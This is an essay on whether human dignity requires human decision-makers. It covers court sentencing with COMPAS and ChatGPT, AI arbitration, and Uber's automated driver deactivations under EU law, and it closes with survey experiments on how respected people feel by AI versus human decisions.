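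Loomis's case is therefore close to a matched comparison, because the same judge would have given the same sentence with or without the software. His lawyer conceded that there would have been no challenge to the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Loomis could still object that the judge saw him partly as a member of a statistical group. But a judge who has seen hundreds of offenders and says that men with twelve arrests usually reoffend is also reasoning from a group, and less precisely. Loomis's objection would therefore rule out a judge's experience along with the software. A narrower objection is that someone must also ask whether the defendant is an exception. The corrections department expected its own staff to do so, and to disagree with the score in about one case in ten.

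The court's solution has a weakness. A score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it will do so most easily when a busy judge does not check whether the defendant is an exception. The justices could require judges to write down independent reasons, but they could not ensure that the judges had reached those reasons without relying on the score.

### A judge who asked ChatGPT

In January 2023 a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, ruled that an autistic boy's health insurer must not charge fees for his treatment. Padilla asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether courts should grant claims like this one, and copied its answers into his judgment. La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso juridico con la ayuda de robot* quotes him saying in a radio interview that such tools should help judges draft, not replace them.

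In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional de Colombia reviewed the case because it was unclear whether a judge or a program had decided it. The Court found no violation of due process. It reasoned that Padilla had already decided the case before using ChatGPT, because his judgment set out his view, the relevant law and his conclusion before discussing the tool. But it found that he had not been transparent enough about the tool. When court staff put the same questions to ChatGPT more than a year later, they got different and more cautious answers. The Court told Colombian judges to follow twelve principles, one of which forbids replacing human reasoning, and stated that the judge who weighs the evidence must be a human being.

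They based that statement on the right to a "natural judge", the judge the law designates in advance for a type of case. They used the word "dignity" when discussing the boy, whose family was extremely poor. His dignity and health would be at risk if the insurer did not pay for transport to all his medical appointments, and Padilla's order had covered only journeys to therapy. The human judges who reviewed the case did more for the boy's dignity by noticing this gap than by settling who had written the judgment.

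The judges' test is sensible because it depends on who made the decision rather than who typed the words. But they inferred the order of Padilla's thinking from the order of his paragraphs, and a judge who had let ChatGPT decide could easily arrange his paragraphs the same way.

### Where judges use AI in 2026

European lawmakers take a similar line in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, which allows AI to support judges but states that "final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A preamble guides how courts interpret a law but does not by itself give defendants an enforceable right. The Act's binding articles classify AI that helps judges interpret facts or apply law as high-risk, so it is subject to requirements such as testing and human oversight.

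In Shenzhen, an AI system launched in June 2024 had assisted in more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经, *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？*, 2026). Officials there hold that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility. California judges have been testing an AI assistant, and Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) note in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that litigants will not know whether it is reviewing their case.

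English courts leave one small decision entirely to an algorithm, which sets the instalments when a debtor admits a debt online and asks for time to pay (Meliniotis 2026, *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*). Either side can ask a judge to reconsider. This does not seem to violate anyone's dignity, perhaps because the debtor has already admitted the debt and calculating the instalments involves no judgment about her.

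In the other examples, a human judge remains formally in charge. But if she signs a draft she has not really examined, the defendant has only token human approval. A US federal court has held that a judge who allegedly relied wholly on AI for an order has judicial immunity, so the litigant cannot sue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*.

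### Who bears the weight of a sentence

The most developed argument from dignity for human judges comes from the American philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI system always reaches the same decisions as human experts, and argues that it would still wrong the people it judges. Her reasoning is roughly this:

- Everyone is owed recognition respect simply as a person.
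- When a decision will change the course of someone's life, respecting her requires that somebody take up the decision as their own, aware of what it will mean for her. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
- A judge has this duty to the particular defendant in front of her because of her role.
- An AI system cannot bear the weight, because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability.
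- So when a court lets AI decide, nobody bears the weight, and the defendant does not get the respect she is owed, even if the decision is correct.

This differs from the common complaint that nobody is accountable for a machine's mistakes, because here the machine has made no mistake. Susienka also thinks statistical systems judge people as members of a category. She writes that she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me".

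Susienka argues that the judge is harmed as well. In her view, a judge who only delivers a sentence chosen by a machine no longer exercises moral judgment. Having to impose a harsh sentence on a real person forces a judge to wonder whether the law is right. Susienka also argues that citizens who leave such decisions to machines gradually stop feeling responsible for their laws. Here she draws on John Dewey, who thought that democracy depends on people having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society.

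History gives some support to this last point. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth forty shillings from a house was a hanging offence, and jurors who did not want to hang a thief often valued the goods at thirty-nine. Parliament eventually abolished most of these death penalties. Software that valued the goods correctly would have led to more hangings and given lawmakers less sign that anything was wrong. But the benefits here are better laws and fewer hangings, which the welfare framing already covers.

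The claim that the judge loses some of her own dignity is weaker. Most people never sentence anyone, and their lives are no less dignified for it. A judge who moves to family court doesn't lose dignity because she stops sentencing burglars. Susienka would probably say that a judge loses dignity by staying in the role while giving up its duties, as when she reads out a sentence she has not thought about. That seems shameful, but mainly because of what she owes the defendant.

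Susienka's argument about the defendant also has to pass the second check, which is whether an objection counts against practices that nearly everyone accepts. Her argument doesn't count against juries, because each juror has to decide about this defendant, even though jurors share the responsibility and usually give no reasons. It does count against mandatory sentences, to which Heyns compared autonomous weapons, because the judge may not believe in the sentence she imposes. It also counts against rushed hearings in which a magistrate barely looks up from the file. Susienka could accept these results, since many people already object to both practices, but then the wrong she describes is common in courts without any AI.

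### Article 6 and the right to be heard

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The drafters in 1950 did not specify that the tribunal must be human, presumably because they did not foresee any other kind. Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, notes that European courts have not yet had to decide a case about an AI judge. The main association of European lawyers called in 2021 for a right to a human judge at every stage of proceedings, and a UN special rapporteur has since told the General Assembly that the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge.

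Zou and Lefley (2025) argue in *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* that dignity, as a principle for interpreting the Convention, protects people from dehumanisation. An AI judge could dehumanise litigants by not hearing them or by denying them human judgment and empathy. They conclude that Article 6, read in this light, strongly suggests that human judges must stay at the core of the judicial process.

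Part of this argument is circular, because it treats the absence of human judgment as a harm, which someone who doubts that people are owed human judgment will not accept. Requiring empathy is also doubtful, because a judge who feels for one side may be unfair to the other, and courts do not overturn sentences because the judge was cold. The strongest part is the claim about being heard, which also fits courts' existing duty to examine the parties' arguments properly.

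On Waldron's status account of dignity, a hearing treats a person as someone with a view of her own that the tribunal must answer. An AI system can already do much of what this requires. It can process everything the defendant submits, ask her about gaps, and address each of her arguments in its reasons. Defenders of human judges therefore have to argue that a hearing involves something more, most likely a person who could be persuaded. When a defendant tells a judge that she stole to pay a violent lender, she is trying to change a person's mind about her. Software may change its output in response to the same words, and may do so more reliably than a judge, but she has not changed anyone's opinion of her.

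How much this matters may depend on what a court is deciding. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in the 1960s that punishment differs from penalties such as parking fines because it expresses condemnation. If that is right, a sentence for burglary conveys blame as well as imposing three years in prison, and blame normally comes from someone who has considered what the person did. A program can calculate the three years, but it is doubtful whether it can blame anyone. One could reply that the community blames the burglar through its laws, whoever or whatever applies them. But the law condemns burglary in general, and someone still has to decide how much blame this burglar deserves, given the violent lender. This seems to best explain why an AI judge feels worse in a criminal court than in a dispute over instalments.

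Even so, the Convention might not require a human to make the first decision. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that officials may punish minor traffic offences as long as the driver can then take the case to a proper court. By the same reasoning, states could probably let software deal with minor offences if a human judge would rehear any case on request. This would be much harder to justify for burglary, where the defendant could be in prison before a judge heard the case.

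Article 6 also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, which can be a reason not to require a human judge. If a shortage of judges keeps defendants in jail for months before trial, a court that insists on human judges may breach that guarantee in order to comply with another part of the article. Susienka admits that AI may sometimes be better than a long delay.

### Judges as they are

Real judges often fall short of the attentive judge in these arguments. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Lopes, 2025) reviews research finding that racial, gender and other biases affect how judges set bail, assess witnesses and choose sentences. Lopes does not conclude that AI should replace judges, because AI systems are also biased, their biases are harder to detect, and one system can repeat them across thousands of cases.

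Inconsistency between judges is a separate problem. Suppose twenty judges each sentence 300 burglars a year for very similar crimes. Ten of the judges give three years on average, five give two and five give four. On average, 1,500 burglars would serve a year more than under a typical judge, and another 1,500 would serve a year less. Software that gave everyone three years would leave the total time served unchanged, but a burglar's sentence would no longer depend on which judge heard her case.

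On the status account, consistency is a strong point in favour of the software, since people of equal rank should face the same law. Susienka replies that a single AI judge would treat everybody the same but recognise nobody as a moral equal. She is right that equal treatment is not enough, because a court could treat everyone equally badly. But a human judge who gives a defendant her full attention has still not treated him as an equal if she sentences him to a year more than the next judge would. Sentencing guidelines can reduce this problem without removing the judge, as long as judges may still depart from them in unusual cases.

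The indifferent judge raises the same difficulty as the hateful soldier, but the case for a human is stronger in court. Soldiers rarely consider the individuals they kill, whereas judges have a duty to consider the individuals they sentence, explain their decisions in public, and in many cases do the job conscientiously. If a third of defendants come before a judge who really considers them, they get something that software would give nobody. The other two-thirds get a worse version of what software could provide, since a program has time to read the whole file. Whether to keep human judges then depends on how much each group stands to gain or lose, which dignity alone does not settle.

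A court could try to combine the advantages by having software interview each defendant at length and give the judge a summary. Meliniotis warns against this because whoever writes a summary decides which facts matter, and a judge who reads it first will find it hard to see the case any other way. He compares consulting AI in secret to telephoning an old friend for an opinion on a live case, which English law does not allow a decision-maker to do without telling the parties. But law clerks also write summaries for judges, and few people think this deprives defendants of a human judge. The risk is smaller if the defendant can correct the summary and the judge also hears from her directly.

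### Reasons that do not need dignity

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a different argument for human judges. They accept that machines may come to judge more accurately than people, but they object that in a democracy those who make such decisions should be subject to them too. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day be the defendant, which makes her more careful and makes the verdict an act of self-government.

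A human judge with a diplomat's immunity could never be prosecuted. She might still listen closely, worry about each sentence and give careful reasons. She would then bear the moral weight that Susienka requires, but her role would not be reversible, because she could never be the defendant. A defendant who still objected to her would be objecting to the lack of reciprocity, not to a lack of recognition respect. Many people would find this judge odd but would prefer her to a program, which suggests that reciprocity explains only part of the unease about AI judges.

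Reciprocity is also weaker in practice than in theory. A wealthy judge of sixty-five could stand trial for burglary, but she is very unlikely to. The people who write the rules for sentencing software could be sentenced under them too, so a defender of the software can claim that reciprocity still exists between the rule-writers and defendants. The principle that nobody may judge without being liable to judgment is close to Waldron's idea that everyone holds the same high rank, so it may be more a precise statement of what the status account requires than a rival to dignity.

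Accountability is a more independent explanation. Judges can be accountable even though, under the American ruling on judicial immunity, litigants cannot sue them. Meliniotis distinguishes liability from responsibility. Judges are protected from liability so that they can decide without fear, but they remain responsible because they sign their decisions and others can criticise them by name. They also face appeals and, in serious cases, removal. A state could provide much of this accountability for software by making a named official answer for its sentences, though a defendant could still object, like the benefit claimant, that nobody had attended to her.

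The legal scholar Marcin Górski, whom Farooqui discusses, argues that an AI court could never be independent because the people who design and program it would still control it. A government that could change every criminal sentence in the country with one setting would have a power that no minister has over thousands of separate judges. This may be the best practical reason to keep human judges, and it does not depend on what any single defendant is owed.

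Democratic authority explains less of why a defendant might be owed a human judge. If software sentenced people without a law permitting it, defendants would have an obvious complaint, but parliament could remove that complaint by passing such a law. Many human judges are unelected and also get their authority from a law that provides for their appointment.

Another explanation is that courts owe defendants reasons. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents an article by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, who asks whether a court's duty to give reasons limits how far AI can take over before the legal character of the decision changes. Current AI systems write fluent reasons, but those reasons may not have produced the decision. Human judges may also reach a conclusion by instinct and justify it later. But a judge who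 signs her reasons commits herself to them, and a lawyer can hold her to them in the next case. Software could be made to follow its earlier reasons too, which would give later defendants the same protection.

### When both sides choose an AI arbitrator

Arbitration removes one large objection to AI judges, because both sides agree to it. The parties to a contract ask a private decision-maker to settle their dispute, and courts then enforce the award much as they would a judgment. The American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, now offers an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that depend only on documents. As Meliniotis describes it, the parties submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarised them accurately. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes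 it where necessary and issues it.

The parties have not agreed to a decision without a human. How much the human contributes depends on time and money. Suppose an arbitrator reads 30 pages an hour and her fee covers two hours. She can read only 60 pages of a 400-page file and must trust the system's account of the rest. Meliniotis fears that arbitrators in this position will turn from authors into editors, and eventually into mere publishers of the machine's work.

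He also argues that English courts should refuse to enforce a fully autonomous system's awards, even if both sides had agreed to use it. Parties can waive many things, including the right to reasons, but he thinks they cannot waive the requirements that a human take responsibility for the decision and that a court be able to supervise the process. Enforcing an award uses the power of the state against the loser, and he thinks the state may use that power only to back a human judgment.

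This argument is about when the state may use force, and it depends little on dignity. The parties to construction disputes are mostly companies, which have no human dignity to offend. Courts also enforce contracts that let a formula set what one party owes, such as a rent that rises with an official price index. If two builders may tie a payment to an index, it is unclear why they could not tie it to a program's output. Meliniotis would answer that an index sets a price, whereas an arbitrator decides who is right. But if both companies understood what they were choosing and could have chosen a human arbitrator, the loser has little reason to complain.

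Consent to AI arbitration is less convincing when one side wrote the contract. A self-employed plasterer who must accept a large builder's terms or lose the job has agreed only formally. He would have the same complaint about a human arbitrator the builder had chosen, so the problem is his lack of choice.

Criminal courts do not currently let defendants choose software over a human judge, but Susienka considers people who might want to. Someone from a group that judges have long treated unfairly might prefer software, and she would not stop him. If he chooses it freely, it is hard to say that the court has denied him respect, since respecting him includes taking his view of the courts seriously. His choice may still leave others worse off, because the people with the most reason to demand better judges would be the first to stop appearing before them.

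The choice would often be less free than his. A defendant in jail who can have a decision from software tomorrow or a hearing before a judge in five months is likely to take the software, while a defendant on bail can more easily wait. If courts worked this way, poorer defendants would mostly go before machines and richer ones before people, and that kind of two-tier justice is wrong on the status account.

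## Dismissal by software and the right to a human decision

A court must hear a defendant before punishing her, but a company has often had no duty to hear a self-employed driver it suspects of cheating. Ride-hailing firms have used software both to find suspects and to close their accounts. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers, most of them British, had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. In one case, the judges had to decide whether people or software had dismissed four Uber drivers for alleged fraud.

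### Four drivers and an office in Kraków

Uber sent each driver a message saying that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the four messages gave no details, according to *Uber judgment*, a note on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber told the court that software called ERAF had first searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of an "operational risk team" had then made each decision. It said internal protocols required them to look for other facts that might confirm or rule out fraud.

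In 2021 a lower court had accepted that people made these decisions. Fountain Court Chambers (2023) reports that the appeal judges overturned that finding because they wanted evidence that staff had done more than confirm what the software found. Uber could not show how its staff had influenced the outcome. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that brought the cases, adds that the staff worked remotely in Kraków and that Uber never made their qualifications clear. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) reports that the judges also had no example of staff talking to a blocked driver and basing their decision on that conversation. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown that human involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

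The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the judges thought this made real human involvement plausible. The interview was therefore the evidence that separated a human decision from an automated one.

The decisions stopped the drivers from earning money through the app or recovering what they had invested in the work. An accusation of fraud could endanger their taxi licences, and Uber had told one driver that it might also notify the police.

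Both companies refused to explain their systems, arguing that explanations would help fraudsters and competitors. The judges thought a complete refusal was disproportionate and ordered the companies to explain which factors their software considered and how much weight each had. Ola had to explain its "fraud probability scores" and the earnings profiles it used to allocate rides.

Uber did not comply fully. In October 2023 a district judge found that it still owed two of the drivers an explanation. The penalty was growing by €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber had sent the drivers more information about the staff review, which the appeal judges had already dismissed as symbolic. The company has always insisted, as it told TaxiPoint (2023), that "meaningful human review" took place and that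 the rulings concern only a few drivers removed between 2018 and 2020.

In a separate case in February 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers after the company failed to appear. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* quotes Uber's objection that this default judgment was "automatic and not considered".

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine of €824,990,000 on Uber over events between 2018 and 2022. More than 170 French drivers had complained to CNIL, the French regulator, which passed the case to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. According to CNIL's summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". The EDPB's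 *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine.

### Why a signature may not be enough

People who give token approval, signing off a decision without really examining it, are not necessarily lazy. A reviewer with four minutes for each file cannot look for evidence that the software missed. If she overrules the software and is wrong, her manager will blame her, but nobody is likely to blame her for agreeing with it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called people in such positions a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

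Outsiders can't easily tell whether a reviewer's approval is token. If software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and 10 of them are innocent, a careful reviewer will agree with the software 99% of the time and one who approves everything without opening the files will agree 100% of the time, so the agreement rate hardly distinguishes them. A company could test a reviewer by adding 50 files on drivers it knows to be honest and counting how many the reviewer clears. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons.

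On most accounts of dignity, a signature like this achieves nothing. A reviewer who doesn't open the file has not deliberated about the driver, so she cannot have shown him recognition respect. On the status account, the driver was due a chance to answer and a reply to what he said, and a signature provides neither. Token approval may even be worse than open automation, because a company that tells a driver "our team has reviewed your case" when nobody has is deceiving him. He may give up an appeal he would have made if he had known that only software had considered his case.

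### Where the legal right comes from

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

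The idea of a right to a human decision is older than the GDPR. France's data protection law of 1978 barred judges from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on a computer profile of them. The EU adopted a general version of the rule in 1995. When the European Commission proposed it, officials worried that people would lose the chance to influence decisions that mattered to them. They also anticipated token approval, in which human decision-makers trust a computer's apparently objective result and give up their own responsibility.

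German constitutional law provided a more explicit link to dignity. In 1969 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state would violate a person's dignity by compulsorily registering and cataloguing their whole personality, because this would treat them as a thing. The court still upheld the household survey that had led to the case. The legal scholar Meg Leta Jones argued in 2017 that European lawmakers adopted the right to a human in the loop to protect dignity, while American lawmakers tended to see computers as fairer and more objective than people. Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention dignity, but the regulation's article on employment requires national rules on workers' data to safeguard it.

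The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company can add a person at the end and claim that Article 22 no longer applies. European data regulators have tried to close it with guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, that a human may really make the final decision while an algorithm still plays a crucial part. The Amsterdam judges limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, so someone subject to such a mixed decision would not get one.

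The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA refused to explain the score in detail and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so she could not get an explanation from anyone. The judges ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if Uber's staff nearly always follow a fraud warning, the warning may count as the decision even if a person signs it afterwards. This is a sensible way to treat token approval, though the meaning of "strongly" is open to dispute. The judges reasoned mainly from the risk that she would be left without protection, and did not need a theory of dignity.

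### Rules for platform work

The EU went further for people who work through apps. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires "a human being" to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Unlike Article 22, it makes no exception for workers who consent. Staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and platforms may not punish them for doing so, which addresses one reason staff approve its decisions without properly reviewing them. Workers can also demand written reasons and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

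The directive depends on national laws, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass, and many were late. In May the German government was still drafting its law, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU in August as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to apply from January 2027. In a country that has missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, so he has to rely on the weaker protection of Article 22.

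On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding global standard for platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists algorithmic management among the subjects the Convention covers, and Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes that it applies to both employees and the self-employed. The proposals that the ILO circulated while preparing the treaty included written explanations and human review of automated decisions. That is less than the EU requires, because the review may come only after the driver has lost his income. The Convention also binds only the states that ratify it.

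### The case against a general right

Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago is the best-known critic in American law of a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible justifications: that humans are more accurate, that people need to take part and give their reasons, that machines do not consider individuals or reason properly, and that automation harms wider society. He finds that none of them supports a general right. Humans also make mistakes and often give no reasons, and a person who faces an overworked official may find the process as baffling as any algorithm.

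Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, meaning a decision by a tested system that protects privacy, equality and due process. He uses Flint, Michigan, to illustrate the drawback of insisting on human decisions. The city had software that was good at finding dangerous lead water pipes, but in 2018, under pressure from residents, it went back to human judgment and found far fewer of these pipes.

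He also argues that a machine may serve dignity better. Someone who applies for welfare in person has to let a powerful stranger, who may dislike her, examine her failings. She might prefer software that cannot sneer at her. This is a strong reply to anyone who equates dignity with human contact, but it fits the Uber drivers less well. They objected that Uber had accused them of dishonesty and would not listen, rather than that a stranger had looked too closely at their lives.

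Huq's argument is narrower than its title suggests. He discusses decisions by the state, not by private companies. He would not use machines for decisions that involve moral judgment, or where there is nothing suitable to predict, and he gives the example of a job in which no measure tracks performance well. Software can often settle the factual question of whether a driver broke a rule on cancellations, but it is harder for software to tell from trip records alone whether he meant to cheat or had a sick child in the car.

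Cary Coglianese, another American law professor, supports Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) and thinks people may one day demand a right to a *machine* decision. He notes that eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who use the system are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This is evidence that people don't always want a human to decide. But the buyers in these disputes want a refund, and they aren't at risk of losing their livelihood or being accused of fraud.

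*The right to human decision* (2026) finds that the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some form of a right to a human decision, as have other bodies that together govern most of the world's population. Many of these endorsements are ethical guidelines rather than enforceable laws. The survey also shows that governments mean different things by the right. It can be a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of machine decisions, or to exclude machines altogether, as the EU has done for platform workers' accounts. The autonomy framing supports the first two better than the third, which stops a driver from choosing software even if he trusts it more than his manager.

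In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), the Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl concludes that the right has failed at everything people expected of it, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity. Research on human reviewers gives him some support. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. He warned that their presence can make a faulty system look acceptable.

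Adams-Prassl wants people involved "before, after, and above the loop". For drivers, that could mean negotiating with Uber over what counts as fraud before the software is used, appealing to a competent person afterwards, and having a regulator audit the whole system. Negotiation and audits give drivers more influence than a reviewer in Kraków did, and they can improve the rules for everyone without anyone considering a particular driver's case. If dignity requires that individual attention, only the appeal provides it.

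His conclusion that the right has failed on dignity also goes further than the Dutch cases support. They show that Uber did not respect the right and that courts took years to enforce it. A right that companies evade may still be worth having, as the minimum wage is. The right would fail more deeply if people got real human review and it did nothing for their standing. The Amsterdam case cannot show whether that happens, because three of the four drivers never got such a review.

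### An accurate dismissal with reasons and an appeal

Two drivers have used fake passenger accounts to collect bonuses. A manager dismisses the first, and software dismisses the second. Both accepted the same terms of work, and both receive the same correct notice with the evidence attached. Both can appeal to the same panel of experienced staff, who will read what they write and speak to them if they wish. The second driver has lost no more money than the first and has the same explanation.

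He might complain that he had no chance to speak before losing his account. That complaint is serious, but it would apply equally if a person had made the decision. Since 1982 another ILO convention has required employers to let workers answer allegations about their conduct before dismissing them, unless that would be unreasonable. Ride-hailing drivers usually lacked such protection because companies classed them as self-employed. Software could meet much of this complaint by sending the driver its evidence and waiting a week for his reply. Today's systems could also question him about his answer and respond to it.

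The remaining problem is that a company accused the driver of dishonesty without anyone there believing it. Courts raised a similar but stronger difficulty about blame. A fraud accusation condemns the driver and can follow him to his next job, so it seems reasonable to ask that someone has considered it and is prepared to stand by it. If the manager in the first case is wrong, she can apologise and be embarrassed when she meets him. The company can apologise for its software too, but the apology would come from people who had never thought he was guilty.

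Dismissal for a low rating is different because it need not involve an accusation. Suppose the app removes drivers whose average over the last 500 trips falls below 4.6 stars. A driver at 4.604 gets one star from a passenger annoyed by traffic, and it replaces an old five-star rating, so his average falls to 4.596. None of the 500 passengers who rated him decided to end his work, and the last did not know that her rating would. The rule is harsh, but it would be no better if a manager applied it by hand. The remedy is a less mechanical rule, which might well include having a person ask what happened.

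For fares, the argument from dignity is weaker still. Stichting WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, is suing Uber in a Dutch collective action. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its claim, argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets pay and allocates rides. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. No court has yet ruled on the claim. If the figures are right, the drivers have a strong complaint about money and secrecy. But nobody could sensibly want a person to set the price of every trip, and few passengers or drivers ever thought it undignified for a taxi meter to calculate the fare.

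Human employers can also dismiss people with contempt. In March 2022 the British company P&O Ferries dismissed nearly 800 seafarers without warning, many of them through a recorded video message. Directors made the decision and a manager delivered it, yet the public reacted much as it does to dismissal by software. The complaint that nobody considered the workers as individuals applies to both kinds of dismissal, so it cannot justify a rule that applies only to software. A defender of dignity can answer that the law should forbid both by giving workers a right to a hearing before dismissal, with a human decision as one part of it.

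Whether a human should decide every case also depends on how much time the company's staff have. If they have 500 hours for 1,000 deactivations, they can give each one half an hour. If software decides first and 150 drivers appeal, the same staff can spend more than three hours on each appeal. Reviewing only appeals gives real attention to the people who ask for it, while reviewing every case risks turning into token approval as the number of cases grows. But some wrongly accused drivers will not appeal, because they write the language badly or have already found other work, and those who do appeal may go unpaid while they wait. A platform could reduce that harm by keeping accounts open until the appeal ends, except where passengers may be in danger. The EU's rule protects the drivers who would never have appealed, if someone reads their files.

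## Experiments on whether people feel respected by an AI's decision

Arguments about a right to a human decision often rest on guesses about how people feel. Huq supposes that a welfare applicant might prefer software that cannot sneer at her, and researchers can test that by asking people like her. Asking defendants how they feel would not test Susienka's claim that a correct AI verdict still wrongs them, because a defendant could be wronged without minding. Most of the experiments use short invented stories, called vignettes. Some participants read that a person made a decision, others read the same story with an AI in that role, and the researchers compare their reactions.

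### Interviews about automated refusals

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a small British city. Each read 15 cases in which a computer made an unwelcome decision, such as refusing a promotion or freezing a bank account, and discussed their reactions. One objected that the computer was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignoring the man's actual ability. Another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". A third found a system "mean" because its cut-off was so exact.

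The interviewees accepted some of the decisions, though. One agreed with refusing a loan to an applicant who already had debts, and another approved of a refusal that stated how much more income the applicant would have needed. Many of their complaints were about statistics or missing reasons, but a human clerk can also rely on statistics and give no reasons. A computer decided every case, so the interviews cannot show whether a clerk using the same cut-off would have seemed less mean.

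The researchers also tried out questions about interactional justice, psychologists' term for whether decision-makers treat people with dignity and respect. Early testers found the questions hard to interpret, partly because they seemed to make sense only for human decision-makers, so the researchers dropped them. One interviewee had a similar difficulty with fairness and said, "You can't really make a judgement about a computer".

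### Kidneys, ventilators and diagnoses

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, asked about dignity. They recruited 743 North Americans online and kept the 478 who passed most of the attention checks. Each participant read two or three of 20 vignettes, which were versions of five stories. Three stories were about diagnosis (an anxiety disorder, an eye disease and skin cancer) and two were about scarce care (a kidney and a ventilator). In each version, either a healthcare professional or an "AI healthcare app" decided, using the same data, and the outcome was either good or bad. For scarce care, the good outcome was getting the kidney or ventilator. For diagnosis, the researchers counted being diagnosed as the good outcome, even with skin cancer, because it explained the patient's symptoms.

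Participants then answered questions, most of them on five-point scales. Four questions measured respectful treatment, including whether the decision-maker had treated them with dignity. Five measured dehumanisation, including whether the decision-maker was treating them "as if I were an object", which is close to the German object formula. Other questions covered trust, satisfaction with the outcome and, on a seven-point scale, whether the decision-maker was appropriate. The average scores for respectful treatment and dehumanisation were as follows.

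| | Human, good outcome | AI, good outcome | Human, bad outcome | AI, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful treatment, diagnosis | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Respectful treatment, scarce care | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Dehumanisation, diagnosis | 2.50 | 3.17 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Dehumanisation, scarce care | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

In diagnosis, people felt more respected by a human than by the AI, by 0.30 points when the outcome was good and 0.41 when it was bad. A good outcome raised the respect score by only 0.14 with the human and 0.25 with the AI, differences small enough to be chance. In the stories about scarce care, the outcome mattered more than who decided. Getting the kidney or ventilator raised the score by 0.49 when a human decided and 0.57 when the AI did. The human scored higher than the AI by 0.18 when the outcome was good and 0.26 when it was bad, but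 these differences could be chance.

The dehumanisation scores depended much more on who decided. The AI scored between 0.48 and 0.69 points worse than the human in all four comparisons. People who received a kidney or ventilator from the AI felt more dehumanised (3.31) than people whom a human had refused (3.01). These differences are moderate, since individual scores typically varied by about a point around the average.

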